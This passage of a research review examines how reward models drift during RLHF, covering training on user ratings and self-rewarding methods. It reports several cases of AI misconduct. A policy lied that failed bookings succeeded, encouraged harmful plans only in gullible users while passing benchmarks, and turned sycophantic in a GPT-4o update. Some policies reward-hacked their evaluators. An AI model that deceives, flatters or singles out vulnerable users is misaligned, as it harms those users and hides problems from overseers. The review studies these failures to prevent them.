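| Those he has at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 |
| Those he has at the end | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 | 0 |

If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at that step, changing him earns more than respecting his wishes. With two steps the loss and gain cancel out, and with ten the system would earn 800. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a simple setting in which a person can change once and never change back. If the changed person can provide a higher average reward in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will always earn more by changing them.

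Planning over a shorter period doesn't remove the problem. Clickbait gets more clicks today but later makes people trust the recommendations less, so a system that looks only one step ahead chooses it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

Sticking to the original preferences looks safer in the table only because Bob started out with preferences that most readers share. If the system first meets him when he is already a conspiracy theorist, then under the same rule, it would keep him that way and pull him back if he starts to lose interest. Retraining the reward model may not help, because Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories each time. This seriously limits methods that collect new human comparisons between rounds, because recent labels can accurately record preferences that the AI produced.

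Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An assistant that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight rules for deciding which preferences count, and matches several to existing practice. Recommender systems that learn from clicks resemble the rule that judges each step by the user's preferences at that moment. Standard RLHF is closer to the rule that uses the user's final preferences, because judges rate an answer after reading it, when flattery or misleading claims in it may already have swayed them.

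The more cautious rules can instead be too restrictive. One allows the system to act only in ways that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as inaction. Bob's two versions want opposite things, so in his case the system can only do nothing. The rule could also prevent a tutor or a therapy chatbot from changing how someone thinks, which may be its job.

Good and bad influence can produce the same numbers. If Bob were a child who hated piano practice and later came to love it, the table would look the same, but many people would approve of the teacher who made him practise. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no general rule, and that developers will have to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable. Their deliberately simple examples prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often an AI system trained on real people would fail in these ways.

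### Training on users' approval

Chatbot companies have good reasons to train on their users' ratings. Ratings cost nothing, unlike comparisons by paid raters, and they keep arriving as the model and its users change. They also come from the people who asked the questions, which could help a company adapt its answers to individual users.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a policy might learn from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate the users. In each round, the policy talked to these users and received thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which the researchers used to train the policy for the next round.

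Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, the policy learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. It also left out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful, and agreed with extreme political views. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed similar problems.

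In those runs, the policy could exploit every simulated user's ratings, so it isn't surprising that it did. In a second, more informative test, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users in the therapy conversations easy to manipulate, with background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The policy learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful plans, while giving the other 98% suitable advice. It scored no worse than before training on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

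The researchers tried two main remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved benchmark scores but did little to change the policy's behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, this stopped the policy from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

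Most of this evidence is about exploiting users' existing preferences, not changing them. Each therapy conversation had only one exchange, so the policy had no opportunity to change someone and benefit later. The task in which users ask whether to try something harmful is the closest match to Bob, because persuading them to do it led to better ratings later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues admit this set-up is unrealistic. When they tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much.

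They also had no real users, so the experiment can't show how many people would reward this kind of behaviour. They argue that very few might be enough. Paid judges are probably harder to exploit in this way, because the policy usually has no information about the individual who will rate its answer.

### What happened in real products

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the system prompt on 27 April to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

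The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including ones to memory and training data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison with the ratings removed, so it isn't clear how much of the problem the ratings caused. It also said the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

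The episode is better evidence about testing. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user results. Those results relied partly on the same kind of ratings used to train the update, so they were unlikely to reveal a preference for flattery. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests and block releases over behavioural problems even when user tests looked good.

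OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in a forum post called *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This resembles the clickbait problem, in which immediate approval hides later harm. In its own *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all. If 2% of them were as easy to exploit as the simulated users, that would be 10 million people.

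Training on user reactions can also produce measurable gains. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes A/B tests that gave some users the existing model and others a new one trained to earn more "Love" reactions. One new model increased the rate of these reactions by 9.7% and another by 28%. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%, but the larger one is clearly more than chance, with an interval of about 19% to 37%.

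But love reactions were rare. The reported differences imply a starting rate of about 0.1%, which the 28% gain raised to about 0.13%. The few users who react may not represent everyone else, although a small change in the rate could reflect a wider improvement.

The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat or companionship. This could mean the new models were warmer and more enjoyable to talk to, which is a benefit if people wanted that. It could also mean they agreed with people more, and Love reactions alone can't distinguish between the two. Asking people a month later whether the advice had helped would be a better test. Carroll and colleagues' reasoning applies there too, though, because by then the AI may have influenced what people count as help.

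## Can a reward model be updated during training without new human labels?

Developers who can't afford fresh comparisons, and don't want to train on users' reactions, can have software label the policy's new answers. This goes further than the reweighting that Ackermann and colleagues used, which only changes how much each old human label counts. Most of these methods repeat the same loop:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts.
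2. Some source other than a human judge marks some of the answers as better or worse.
3. The reward model trains on those marks.
4. The policy trains against the updated reward model.

The methods differ mostly in step 2. The marks can come from an answer key, a set of real examples, another language model or even the reward model itself. If the source has no information about quality that the reward model lacks, refitting is unlikely to correct the reward model's mistakes, however often it happens.

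### Making pairs from an answer key

A program can check the policy's final answer to a maths problem against a known answer without a reward model, but these programs are sensitive to format. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan et al., 2025) tested one called Math-Verify on a benchmark of model-written solutions. It accepted 360 solutions, of which 345 were correct, so its precision was 96%. But the benchmark contained 549 correct solutions, so its recall was only 63%. Many of the correct solutions it missed gave the answer in a form it couldn't parse.

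A reward model copes better with unusual formats, but a policy can learn to exploit it. Cooper therefore uses the reward model to score the policy's answers and the rule to help keep the reward model accurate. The reward model reads the problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution, and estimates whether the solution is correct. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, the reward model scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.
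2. The software picks one solution at random from those that the rule accepts.
3. An assistant model rewrites this solution so that it reaches a wrong answer. If the rule still accepts the result, the assistant tries again.
4. The reward model trains to score the original above the rewritten version.

Solutions that the rule rejects would be a simpler source of wrong examples, but a less reliable one. Of the 738 solutions that Math-Verify rejected on the benchmark, 204 (28%) were correct. Training the reward model to treat these as wrong would teach it to reject correct solutions too. A rejection is more reliable when the solution is a rewrite of one the rule could already parse, because the rewrite has probably changed the answer rather than the format.

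Hong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with and without these updates. With a fixed reward model, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark began to drop at about step 120, falling from 58% to below 52%, while the training reward jumped to nearly 1, its maximum. They report only 29.7% for the fixed reward model in their main results, so accuracy presumably kept falling. With Cooper's updates, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%.

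This is good evidence that the updates kept the reward model usable, but not that training the policy required a reward model. Using Math-Verify alone as the reward gave 57.55% on MATH500, with no collapse. Across five maths benchmarks, Cooper averaged 58.02% and Math-Verify alone averaged 57.48%. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the averages were 42.69% and 42.19%. A gap of half a point could easily come from chance differences between training runs.

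The reward model's accuracy on the benchmark hardly changed, going from 89.4% before policy training to around 89.7% throughout Cooper's updates. The version that let the policy collapse was therefore almost as accurate on the benchmark as the updated versions that didn't. The benchmark doesn't contain the strange solutions that a policy finds by optimising against a particular reward model, so a good score is weak evidence that the policy won't exploit the reward model during training.

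Cooper removes the need for human comparisons but still requires a reference answer for every problem, which puts it on the lowest rung of Yang and colleagues' ladder. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't be used for tasks where no program can check whether an answer is correct.

### Searching for answers that the reward model gets wrong

Most preference data has no objectively correct answers to check a reward model against. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) propose REFORM, a method that uses the reward model to search for its own mistakes. They identify mistakes without asking a person by inferring a response's quality from the policy that generated it.

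The search for good answers that the reward model scores low starts with a policy that already follows people's preferences. At each step, it takes the policy's most probable next tokens and picks one that keeps the reward low, with an extra term to keep the text fluent. The answer should still be good, because every token was among the policy's likely choices. The search for bad answers with high scores uses a policy trained on reversed preference labels and steers it towards high rewards.

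REFORM keeps a variant only if the reward model misranks it against the original pair, for example by scoring a good variant below the answer that people rejected. Pathmanathan and Huang searched for variants of 5% of the original pairs. They chose the pairs that the reward model already fitted best, because earlier work suggested that these influence training most. Each pair can supply both a good and a bad variant, so this enlarged one dataset by about 10%, from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. The researchers then retrained the reward model from scratch.

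To test the result, they padded answers with unnecessary text, repeated or misspelled harmful phrases, and put harmful words in capitals. On average, these changes reduced the new reward model's accuracy less than the old one's, although the new model did slightly worse with capitals. On unaltered answers, accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each dataset had only 512 test pairs, so both falls could be due to chance.

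Pathmanathan and Huang refit the reward model before policy training begins, so their experiments don't show whether it can stay accurate as the policy changes. A developer could repeat the search between rounds of training. Pathmanathan and Huang also suggest asking people to label the failures the search finds, which might be a good use of a small labelling budget.

### Using the reward model's own scores

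Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, do without answer keys, human labels and outside judges during training. Their method, SAVE, gives the reward model a second output, called a value head, which reads only the prompt and predicts the average score of the policy's answers to it. This prediction serves as a threshold:

a(x, y) = R(x, y) − V(x)

The reward model gives answer y to prompt x a score R, and a value head predicts the average score V. An answer counts as good if a = R − V is positive and bad if it is negative. The reward model trains to score good answers further above V and bad answers further below it. The value head then trains to predict the new average.

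SAVE ignores answers that score too close to the threshold V. It converts each answer's distance from V, the size of a, into a number between 0.5 and 1 using the same S-shaped function as the Bradley–Terry formula, then drops answers whose number is below a cutoff. Suppose V is 2 and three answers score 3.1, 2.1 and 0.7. Their distances from V are 1.1, 0.1 and 1.3, which convert to 0.75, 0.52 and 0.79. With a cutoff of 0.7, SAVE drops the middle answer, raises the first answer's score and lowers the third's. The cutoff falls during training, so SAVE gradually includes answers closer to the threshold. It skips any prompt whose remaining answers are all on the same side of the threshold.

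The separate threshold matters because some prompts are easy and others hard. If SAVE labeled the best-scoring answer good and the worst-scoring one bad, it would distinguish between them even when both were correct. Wang, Wu and colleagues tried this, and the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks barely changed from its initial 76.0%. With SAVE it rose to 76.7% or 77.3%, depending on which policy generated the answers.

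Part of that gain may come from extra training of any kind. Training the same reward model for longer on old preference data gave 76.4%, and SAVE with a frozen policy gave 76.4% or 76.5%. Answers from a changing policy therefore seem to add 0.3 to 0.8 points.

A small change to the method, replacing the predicted average with the actual average score of each group of answers, also cut accuracy to about 69%. One likely reason is that any group with unequal scores has some answers below its average, so the reward model learns to mark down answers even when all of them are good. This loss is much larger than SAVE's gain, which suggests that labels from a reward model's own scores need to be used carefully.

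The policies improved. For the stronger of the two, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-5.2 on AlpacaEval 2 was 51.7% with ordinary GRPO and 53.3% with SAVE. Training a new policy on the finished reward model gave 54.2%. On Arena-Hard, a harder set of prompts, ordinary GRPO reduced the win rate from 31.9% to 30.2%, while SAVE raised it to 33.5%. GPT-4.1-mini, which was not part of the training loop, judged both tests, but no humans did. All the models had 3 or 4 billion parameters.

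Wang, Wu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training the policy exposes the reward model's errors, but exposing an error doesn't correct it. If the reward model overrates flattery, a flattering answer will score above the threshold, SAVE will count it as good, and the update will raise its score again.

### Training a proof writer and its checker together

A mathematical proof can reach the right conclusion by bad reasoning, so an answer key isn't enough to grade it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to read proofs and used it as the reward model for a prover, the policy that writes them. The verifier lists the faults it finds and scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

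The training began with human judgement. The team collected 17,503 maths competition problems and generated proofs for them, and experts scored a sample of the proofs. The closer the verifier's score came to the experts', the higher its reward. But the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while describing a fault that wasn't there, so experts also rated its explanations. A second model, the meta-verifier, was trained on those ratings to check whether reported faults were real, and its judgement became part of the verifier's reward. The meta-verifier's average rating of the explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

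The prover also had to assess its own proof, with the verifier deciding how much that assessment was worth. Leaving aside a requirement about format, its reward was

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is high if the prover's verdict matches the verifier's and the faults the prover reports are real. A prover can receive a reward of 0.24 for a completely wrong proof if it accurately explains why the proof fails, but it receives 0 if it calls the same proof perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1.

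As the prover improved, it wrote proofs with subtler errors, which the verifier could miss on a single reading. The team needed labels for these proofs to retrain the verifier, and at first experts supplied them with AI help. In the last two rounds, software replaced the experts:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks several times whether the fault is real, and the majority decides.
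3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis finds a real fault, the proof gets a 1.
5. In any remaining case, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

These labels can be better than the verifier's usual judgement, even though they come from the same system. Reading a proof 64 times catches more errors than reading it once, and checking a reported error is easier than finding it. Retraining on the labels teaches the verifier to find in one reading errors that previously took many readings to find. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but don't give a figure.

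Experts graded the best proofs that the finished system produced for three competitions. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. These results are much stronger evidence than the team's comparison with other models on 91 in-house problems, where the team's own verifier graded the proofs. The experts could have noticed if the prover had learned to fool the verifier, which the in-house comparison would not have revealed.

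The expert grades don't show how much the automatic labels contributed, because Shao and colleagues don't compare the system with one that stopped updating its verifier or one that kept using human labels. The competition results also relied on a large search at test time, which started with 64 proofs per problem and refined them for up to 16 rounds.

### Changing the criteria as the policy changes

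Creative writing and counselling have no answer key, and checking a story isn't much like checking a proof. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keep the reward model fixed for these tasks and change the reward around it. Their method, Dynalize, subtracts a penalty for each bad habit that an answer shows:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

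In Dynalize, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of the policy's recent answers and their scores every five training steps. It looks for undesirable patterns in the answers that training is about to reinforce, and can add one written penalty to a list of penalties. A smaller model then checks every new answer against the list. Dynalize removes a penalty once no answer in the latest sample triggers it.

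The habits were often harmless in a single answer. In counselling, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60% when the policy trained on the reward model alone. In creative writing, nearly every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A preference label compares only two answers to one prompt, so it can't show that the same opening or theme appears in thousands of others. A model that reads many answers together can detect this repetition.

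Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on each task and tracked its quality on separate benchmarks.

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, with Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

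Dynalize produced better policies on both tasks, but quality still declined somewhat after its peak, so the penalties may have slowed reward hacking rather than ended it. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the bad habits Dynalize had found, but the policy still learned to exploit the retrained model. Fixing known faults doesn't remove undiscovered ones, which is a problem for REFORM too.

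Other researchers update rubrics, the written criteria that a language model uses to grade answers. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that compares pairs of answers during training and writes new criteria from the differences. The method beat training on human-written rubrics alone by up to 8 percentage points.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) tests whether an evaluator needs recent answers. After one round of policy training, the researchers continued training the model that writes the rubrics, using answers from either the original policy or the new one. The new policy's answers led to larger gains, while the original policy's answers could make the rubrics worse. New human labels can't explain the benefit, so this is clearer evidence for using recent answers than Bai and colleagues' mixed dataset.

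Criteria can also become uninformative. If they are too strict early in training, every answer gets a low score and GRPO has no score differences to learn from. *EvoRubrics* (2026) addresses this by updating the rubric writer at every step, in competition with the policy. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) instead switches between training the policy and training the rubric writer, depending on how informative the rewards are. Both approaches favour criteria that separate the policy's answers, but a wrong criterion can also do this. For example, "mentions a galaxy" would have separated the stories quite well early in training.

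### Can the policy and its evaluator settle on the same mistake?

The main objection to all these methods is the feedback drift that Yang and colleagues describe, in which a policy and its evaluator adapt to each other instead of to what people want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that the two often develop the same blind spots. Refitting strengthens an error if the source of the new labels shares it, as in the example of SAVE and flattery. The reward keeps rising and the evaluators agree, so no signal inside the training loop reveals the problem.

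*Survive or Collapse* (2026) studies a pair of models, one trained to propose programming tasks and the other to solve them. When the solver's reward came from its own outputs and no filter checked the tasks, the pair settled on answers that were consistent but wrong, with accuracy close to zero on that kind of task. Rewarding the proposer based on real results sped up the collapse, apparently because clearer tasks made it easier for the solver to become consistent. Accuracy stayed high when a filter ran the code to decide which tasks entered training. An outside check on one part of a training loop may therefore fail to help another part, or even make it worse.

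In the most relevant experiment for reward models, *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter video generator against a reward model that takes the generator's internal representation of a video as input. With a fixed reward model, the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps, while measured motion fell from 68 to 28 on a 100-point scale. The generator had learned to produce nearly still videos because they scored well.

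Their method, CoRe, refits the part of the reward model that produces the score, using the generator's latest videos. It compares them with real videos that match the same prompts, some preferred and some not. The reward model learns two things:

- A preferred real video should score above a generated one.
- A preferred real video should score above a less preferred real one.

Without the second comparison, the reward model could succeed just by detecting which videos are real. CoRe also stops rewarding the generator for higher scores once its video scores as high as the matching real one. Two further terms keep the generator close to real videos.

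Su and colleagues also refitted the reward model without the new target and without the term that ties generated videos to preferred real ones. The motion score first rose to between 84 and 90, then fell below 20, much as it had with a fixed reward model, so updating the reward model on current videos was not enough to prevent the collapse. With the full method, the motion score was 87 at step 600, and the average of six quality measures was 84.1, up from 81.4 before training.

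That result is less secure than it looks. One of the collapsing runs had a motion score of 78 at step 400 but fell to 19 by step 750, so stopping at step 600 doesn't rule out a later collapse. The appendix also lists two runs with the same kind of target and anchor, and their six measures average only 81.0 and 81.4 at step 600. Motion improved in those runs, but other measures fell, mainly image quality and subject consistency.

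The objection applies to the other methods to different degrees, because their marks draw on different evidence from outside the loop.

| Method | Evidence from outside the loop | Mistake that could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Cooper | A reference answer for each problem | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| REFORM | The original human preference labels | A bias that those labels share |
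| SAVE | None after the initial reward model | Anything the reward model confidently overrates |
| CoRe | Real videos, some preferred to others | A fault that leaves generated videos close to real ones in the reward model's features |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Expert scores in earlier rounds, then quality checks | A flaw that the verifier misses on every reading |
| Dynalize | A fixed reward model trained on human preferences, and a separate model that writes penalties | A bad habit that the separate model doesn't recognise or mind |

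SAVE is the most exposed to shared error. Its improved benchmark scores show that such an error doesn't have to dominate quickly, but ordinary benchmarks can miss the answers that a policy learns to exploit, as Cooper's results show. Wang, Tian and colleagues cite another method, URPO, in which rewards generated entirely by the model often failed to produce a reliable evaluator. They conclude that outside preference data is still necessary.

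In DeepSeekMath-V2, repeated readings add information only about errors that the verifier catches at least occasionally. If it never catches a certain kind of gap, every proof with that gap gets a score of 1, and retraining teaches the verifier that the gap is acceptable. Experts could estimate how often this happens by grading a random sample of the proofs that scored 1. Dynalize is partly protected because its proposer comes from a different developer than the policy, but the judge that applies the penalties is from the same Qwen family as the policy and may share some of its blind spots.

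Competition between the policy and the evaluator is another possible defence. *EvoRubrics* presents it as a source of useful rewards even without outside supervision. Competition can expose the evaluator's weaknesses because the policy is rewarded for producing outputs that the evaluator overrates. But someone or something still has to identify those outputs as bad, and a competitor that shares the evaluator's standards won't.

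*ARCO* (2026) uses real outcomes to update an evaluator while training AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The evaluator, a second model, writes criteria and scores each step, and its training pushes those scores to add up to the observed result of the whole task. If the agent fails, this training penalizes the evaluator for scoring every step as a success. But many sets of step scores add up to the same total, so the outcome alone can't show which step deserves the credit. For example, if a three-step task succeeds and earns 1, scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 fit the result, and so do scores of 1, 1 and −1.

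Even correct labels can miss a shared error if they cover the wrong answers. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) examines AI judges that developers correct with a few expert labels. Developers usually collect these labels on the current policy's answers, but the answers that the judge overrates most may be rare until training makes them common. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, reward hacking persisted when experts labelled current answers, but decreased when they labelled a sample chosen to include the answers that training would favour. A developer with few trusted labels may therefore do better to use some of them on answers that the policy still rarely gives.

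## Can a model judge its own answers?

Language models can grade text when given instructions in a prompt, so a developer can have the policy score its own answers and then train it on the scores. This replaces most of the human comparisons. It might also keep the reward from becoming outdated as the policy changes, because the judge is the same model and may improve with it. The danger is that the model will give high scores to its own mistakes.

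In several experiments, models trained on their own judgements improved for a few rounds, mostly at ordinary chat. But in most of these experiments, people had first supplied examples of good judgement, and in one, the judge's grades drifted towards full marks as it trained.

### Written principles instead of human comparisons

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early use of a model's judgements. It replaced human labels for harmlessness with AI labels guided by about ten written principles, called a constitution. The starting model had been trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it tended to go along with harmful requests.

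In the first stage, this model answered prompts that people had written to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised its answer according to one of the principles, rewrote it, and repeated the process with other principles drawn at random. In one example, the model recommends an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then notes that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and finally advises against it. The team fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

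In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model chose the better one according to a principle. The team trained a reward model on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness, then trained the policy against it as in ordinary RLHF. The reward model was therefore static, and people still supplied the prompts, the principles and all the helpfulness comparisons.

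Crowdworkers judged the resulting policy less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than policies trained on human harmlessness labels. Part of this advantage may come from a change in the goal. In Anthropic's earlier project, crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the policy learned to give them. This time the team wanted a policy that explained its refusals, and it told the crowdworkers comparing the policies that when two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer the less evasive one.

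To change the goal, a developer can rewrite a few sentences instead of collecting tens of thousands of new labels. Outsiders can also read ten principles far more easily than they can summarise a large dataset. But the reward model learns a model's interpretation of the principles, which readers can't determine from the principles alone. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues also admit that they chose the wording in a fairly ad hoc way, and say that more people should help choose it.

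Anthropic has since given written principles a larger role. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, a researcher in late 2025 extracted long passages of an unannounced "soul document" from a Claude model. The document explains who Claude should be and why, and Anthropic confirmed using supervised training to make its models follow it.

### One model as writer and judge

A Constitutional AI policy still trains against a separate, frozen reward model. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a model without one. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on two sets of seed data from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. One set contained 3,200 instructions with good answers, and the other contained 1,630 examples of grading an answer out of 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. A model wrote these grades,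 but the team kept only those that ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

Each round of self-rewarding then went as follows:

1. A fixed Llama 2 chat model wrote new prompts.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model graded each answer three times, and software averaged the grades.
4. The highest- and lowest-graded answers became a preference pair, unless they tied.
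5. The model trained on these pairs with DPO, and the improved model started the next round.

The first of the paper's three rounds is ordinary fine-tuning on the seed data. The model trained on its own judgements only in the other two, using 3,964 pairs and then 6,942.

| Training so far | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2) | Agreement with human rankings | Answer length, compared with round 1 |
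|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: seed data | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1.0 |
| Round 2: own judgements | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1.4 |
| Round 3: own judgements again | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2.3 |

The model became a slightly better judge even though the new pairs contained no examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading is a kind of instruction-following, so it improves as the model gets better at following instructions. Most of its skill at judging, however, came from the seed data. A model fine-tuned only on the instructions agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. Adding the grading examples raised this by 13.6 points, and the two self-rewarding rounds added another 3.

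The win rates probably overstate the improvement, because answers more than doubled in length and AI judges tend to favour long answers. The researchers also judged answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each one, and found that the later models beat one trained only on the seed instructions by a growing margin. This supports the result, but people often prefer longer answers too.

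Gains were small in mathematics and reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy fell from 60.3% after the first round to 57.7% after the third. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the seed prompts, which included few reasoning tasks. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also notes that self-rewarding has worked poorly in mathematics, and tries having the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

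The training wasn't fully self-contained either. Every 200 steps, Claude 2 compared the model's latest answers with its previous ones to help the team decide when to stop, so an outside judge could catch some failures. The wording of the grading prompt also mattered a great deal, and choosing between prompts required human rankings. Before any training on grading, the model agreed with those rankings 65.1% of the time with the team's prompt, but only 26.6% with another five-point prompt.

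### Training the judge as well

Self-rewarding trains the model to write better answers and improves its judging only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role, the meta-judge, which compares the model's judgements with each other. The same model, here Llama-3-8B-Instruct, plays all three roles.

For each prompt, the model writes seven answers and grades each one 11 times. To train the judge, the software picks the answer whose grades vary most, since that is where the judge is least certain. The meta-judge then compares pairs of judgements of that answer, seeing each pair in both orders, and chooses the more accurate judgement. A formula like Bradley–Terry turns these choices into a score for every judgement. The highest- and lowest-scoring judgements become a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs together with the usual pairs of answers.

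The researchers also limited the growth in answer length. They preferred the shortest answer with a grade at or near the highest and rejected the longest answer with a grade at or near the lowest. For example, if the grades run from 3 to 5 and the tolerance is 10% of that range, the preferred answer is the shortest one that scores at least 4.8.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* compares meta-rewarding with self-rewarding that has the same kind of length control, using length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 22.9%, and fine-tuning on the grading examples raised its win rate to 25.5%.

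| Round | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Most of the improvement came from self-rewarding with length control, which is stronger evidence for the original idea than Yuan and colleagues' unadjusted win rates. It's less clear how much the meta-judge added. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, yet meta-rewarding's lead over self-rewarding had shrunk to less than a point by round three and became large only in round four, when the two methods also used different length tolerances. On Arena-Hard, meta-rewarding finished at 29.1% and self-rewarding at 27.3%, a gap smaller than the margin of error.

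The judge's accuracy followed a similar pattern. When each model picked the best and worst of its own answers, GPT-4 agreed with the meta-rewarding model 61.6% of the time after two rounds, compared with 54.9% for the self-rewarding model. By round four the rates were nearly equal, at 64.5% and 64.4%. Training the judge may therefore have sped up the improvement without making it larger. Agreement with human rankings also rose, but the gain didn't last into later rounds.

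The researchers stopped training the judge because the meta-judge had developed a strong bias. When two judgements gave different grades, it chose the higher one 63% of the time before training and 98% after one round. When the grades were the same, it chose whichever judgement came first 48% of the time before training and 88% afterwards.

This bias spread to the judge. If the meta-judge nearly always prefers the higher grade, training teaches the judge to give higher grades whether or not the answers deserve them. The average grade rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left less room to separate good answers from better ones. A meta-judge can correct careless judgements, but it is the same model with a different prompt, and nothing in the training loop supplied evidence that a grade was too high.

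### When a reward model labels its own data

A separate reward model can also learn from its own judgements. In pseudo-labelling, a model labels new data and then trains on those labels as if they were correct. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) applies this to reward models:

1. The reward model trains on a small set of human labels.
2. It labels answers that nobody has judged.
3. A filter keeps only labels that the reward model is confident about, and changes what it selects as the reward model learns.
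4. The reward model retrains on the selected labels, and the process repeats until the filter finds nothing more to keep or training stops improving.

The policy trains against the reward model only after that. This approach gets more use out of the human labels, but it doesn't keep the reward model up to date with the policy, because the reward model is fixed before the policy starts to change.

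Semi-supervised reward modelling, a similar method from 2024, keeps only the pairs where the reward model's confidence in its predicted preference is above a threshold. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a threshold of 90% means that the two answers' scores must differ by at least 2.2. If the model's confidence is accurate, at most about a tenth of the selected labels should be wrong.

The reward model also learns the least from confident labels. A pseudo-label that matches a 90% prediction adds only 0.11 to the loss, while a human label that contradicts the prediction adds 2.3. Pseudo-labels therefore rarely reverse a prediction, but they can help the reward model apply what it has already learned to unfamiliar kinds of answers, for instance by linking features of new answers to quality it can detect in other ways.

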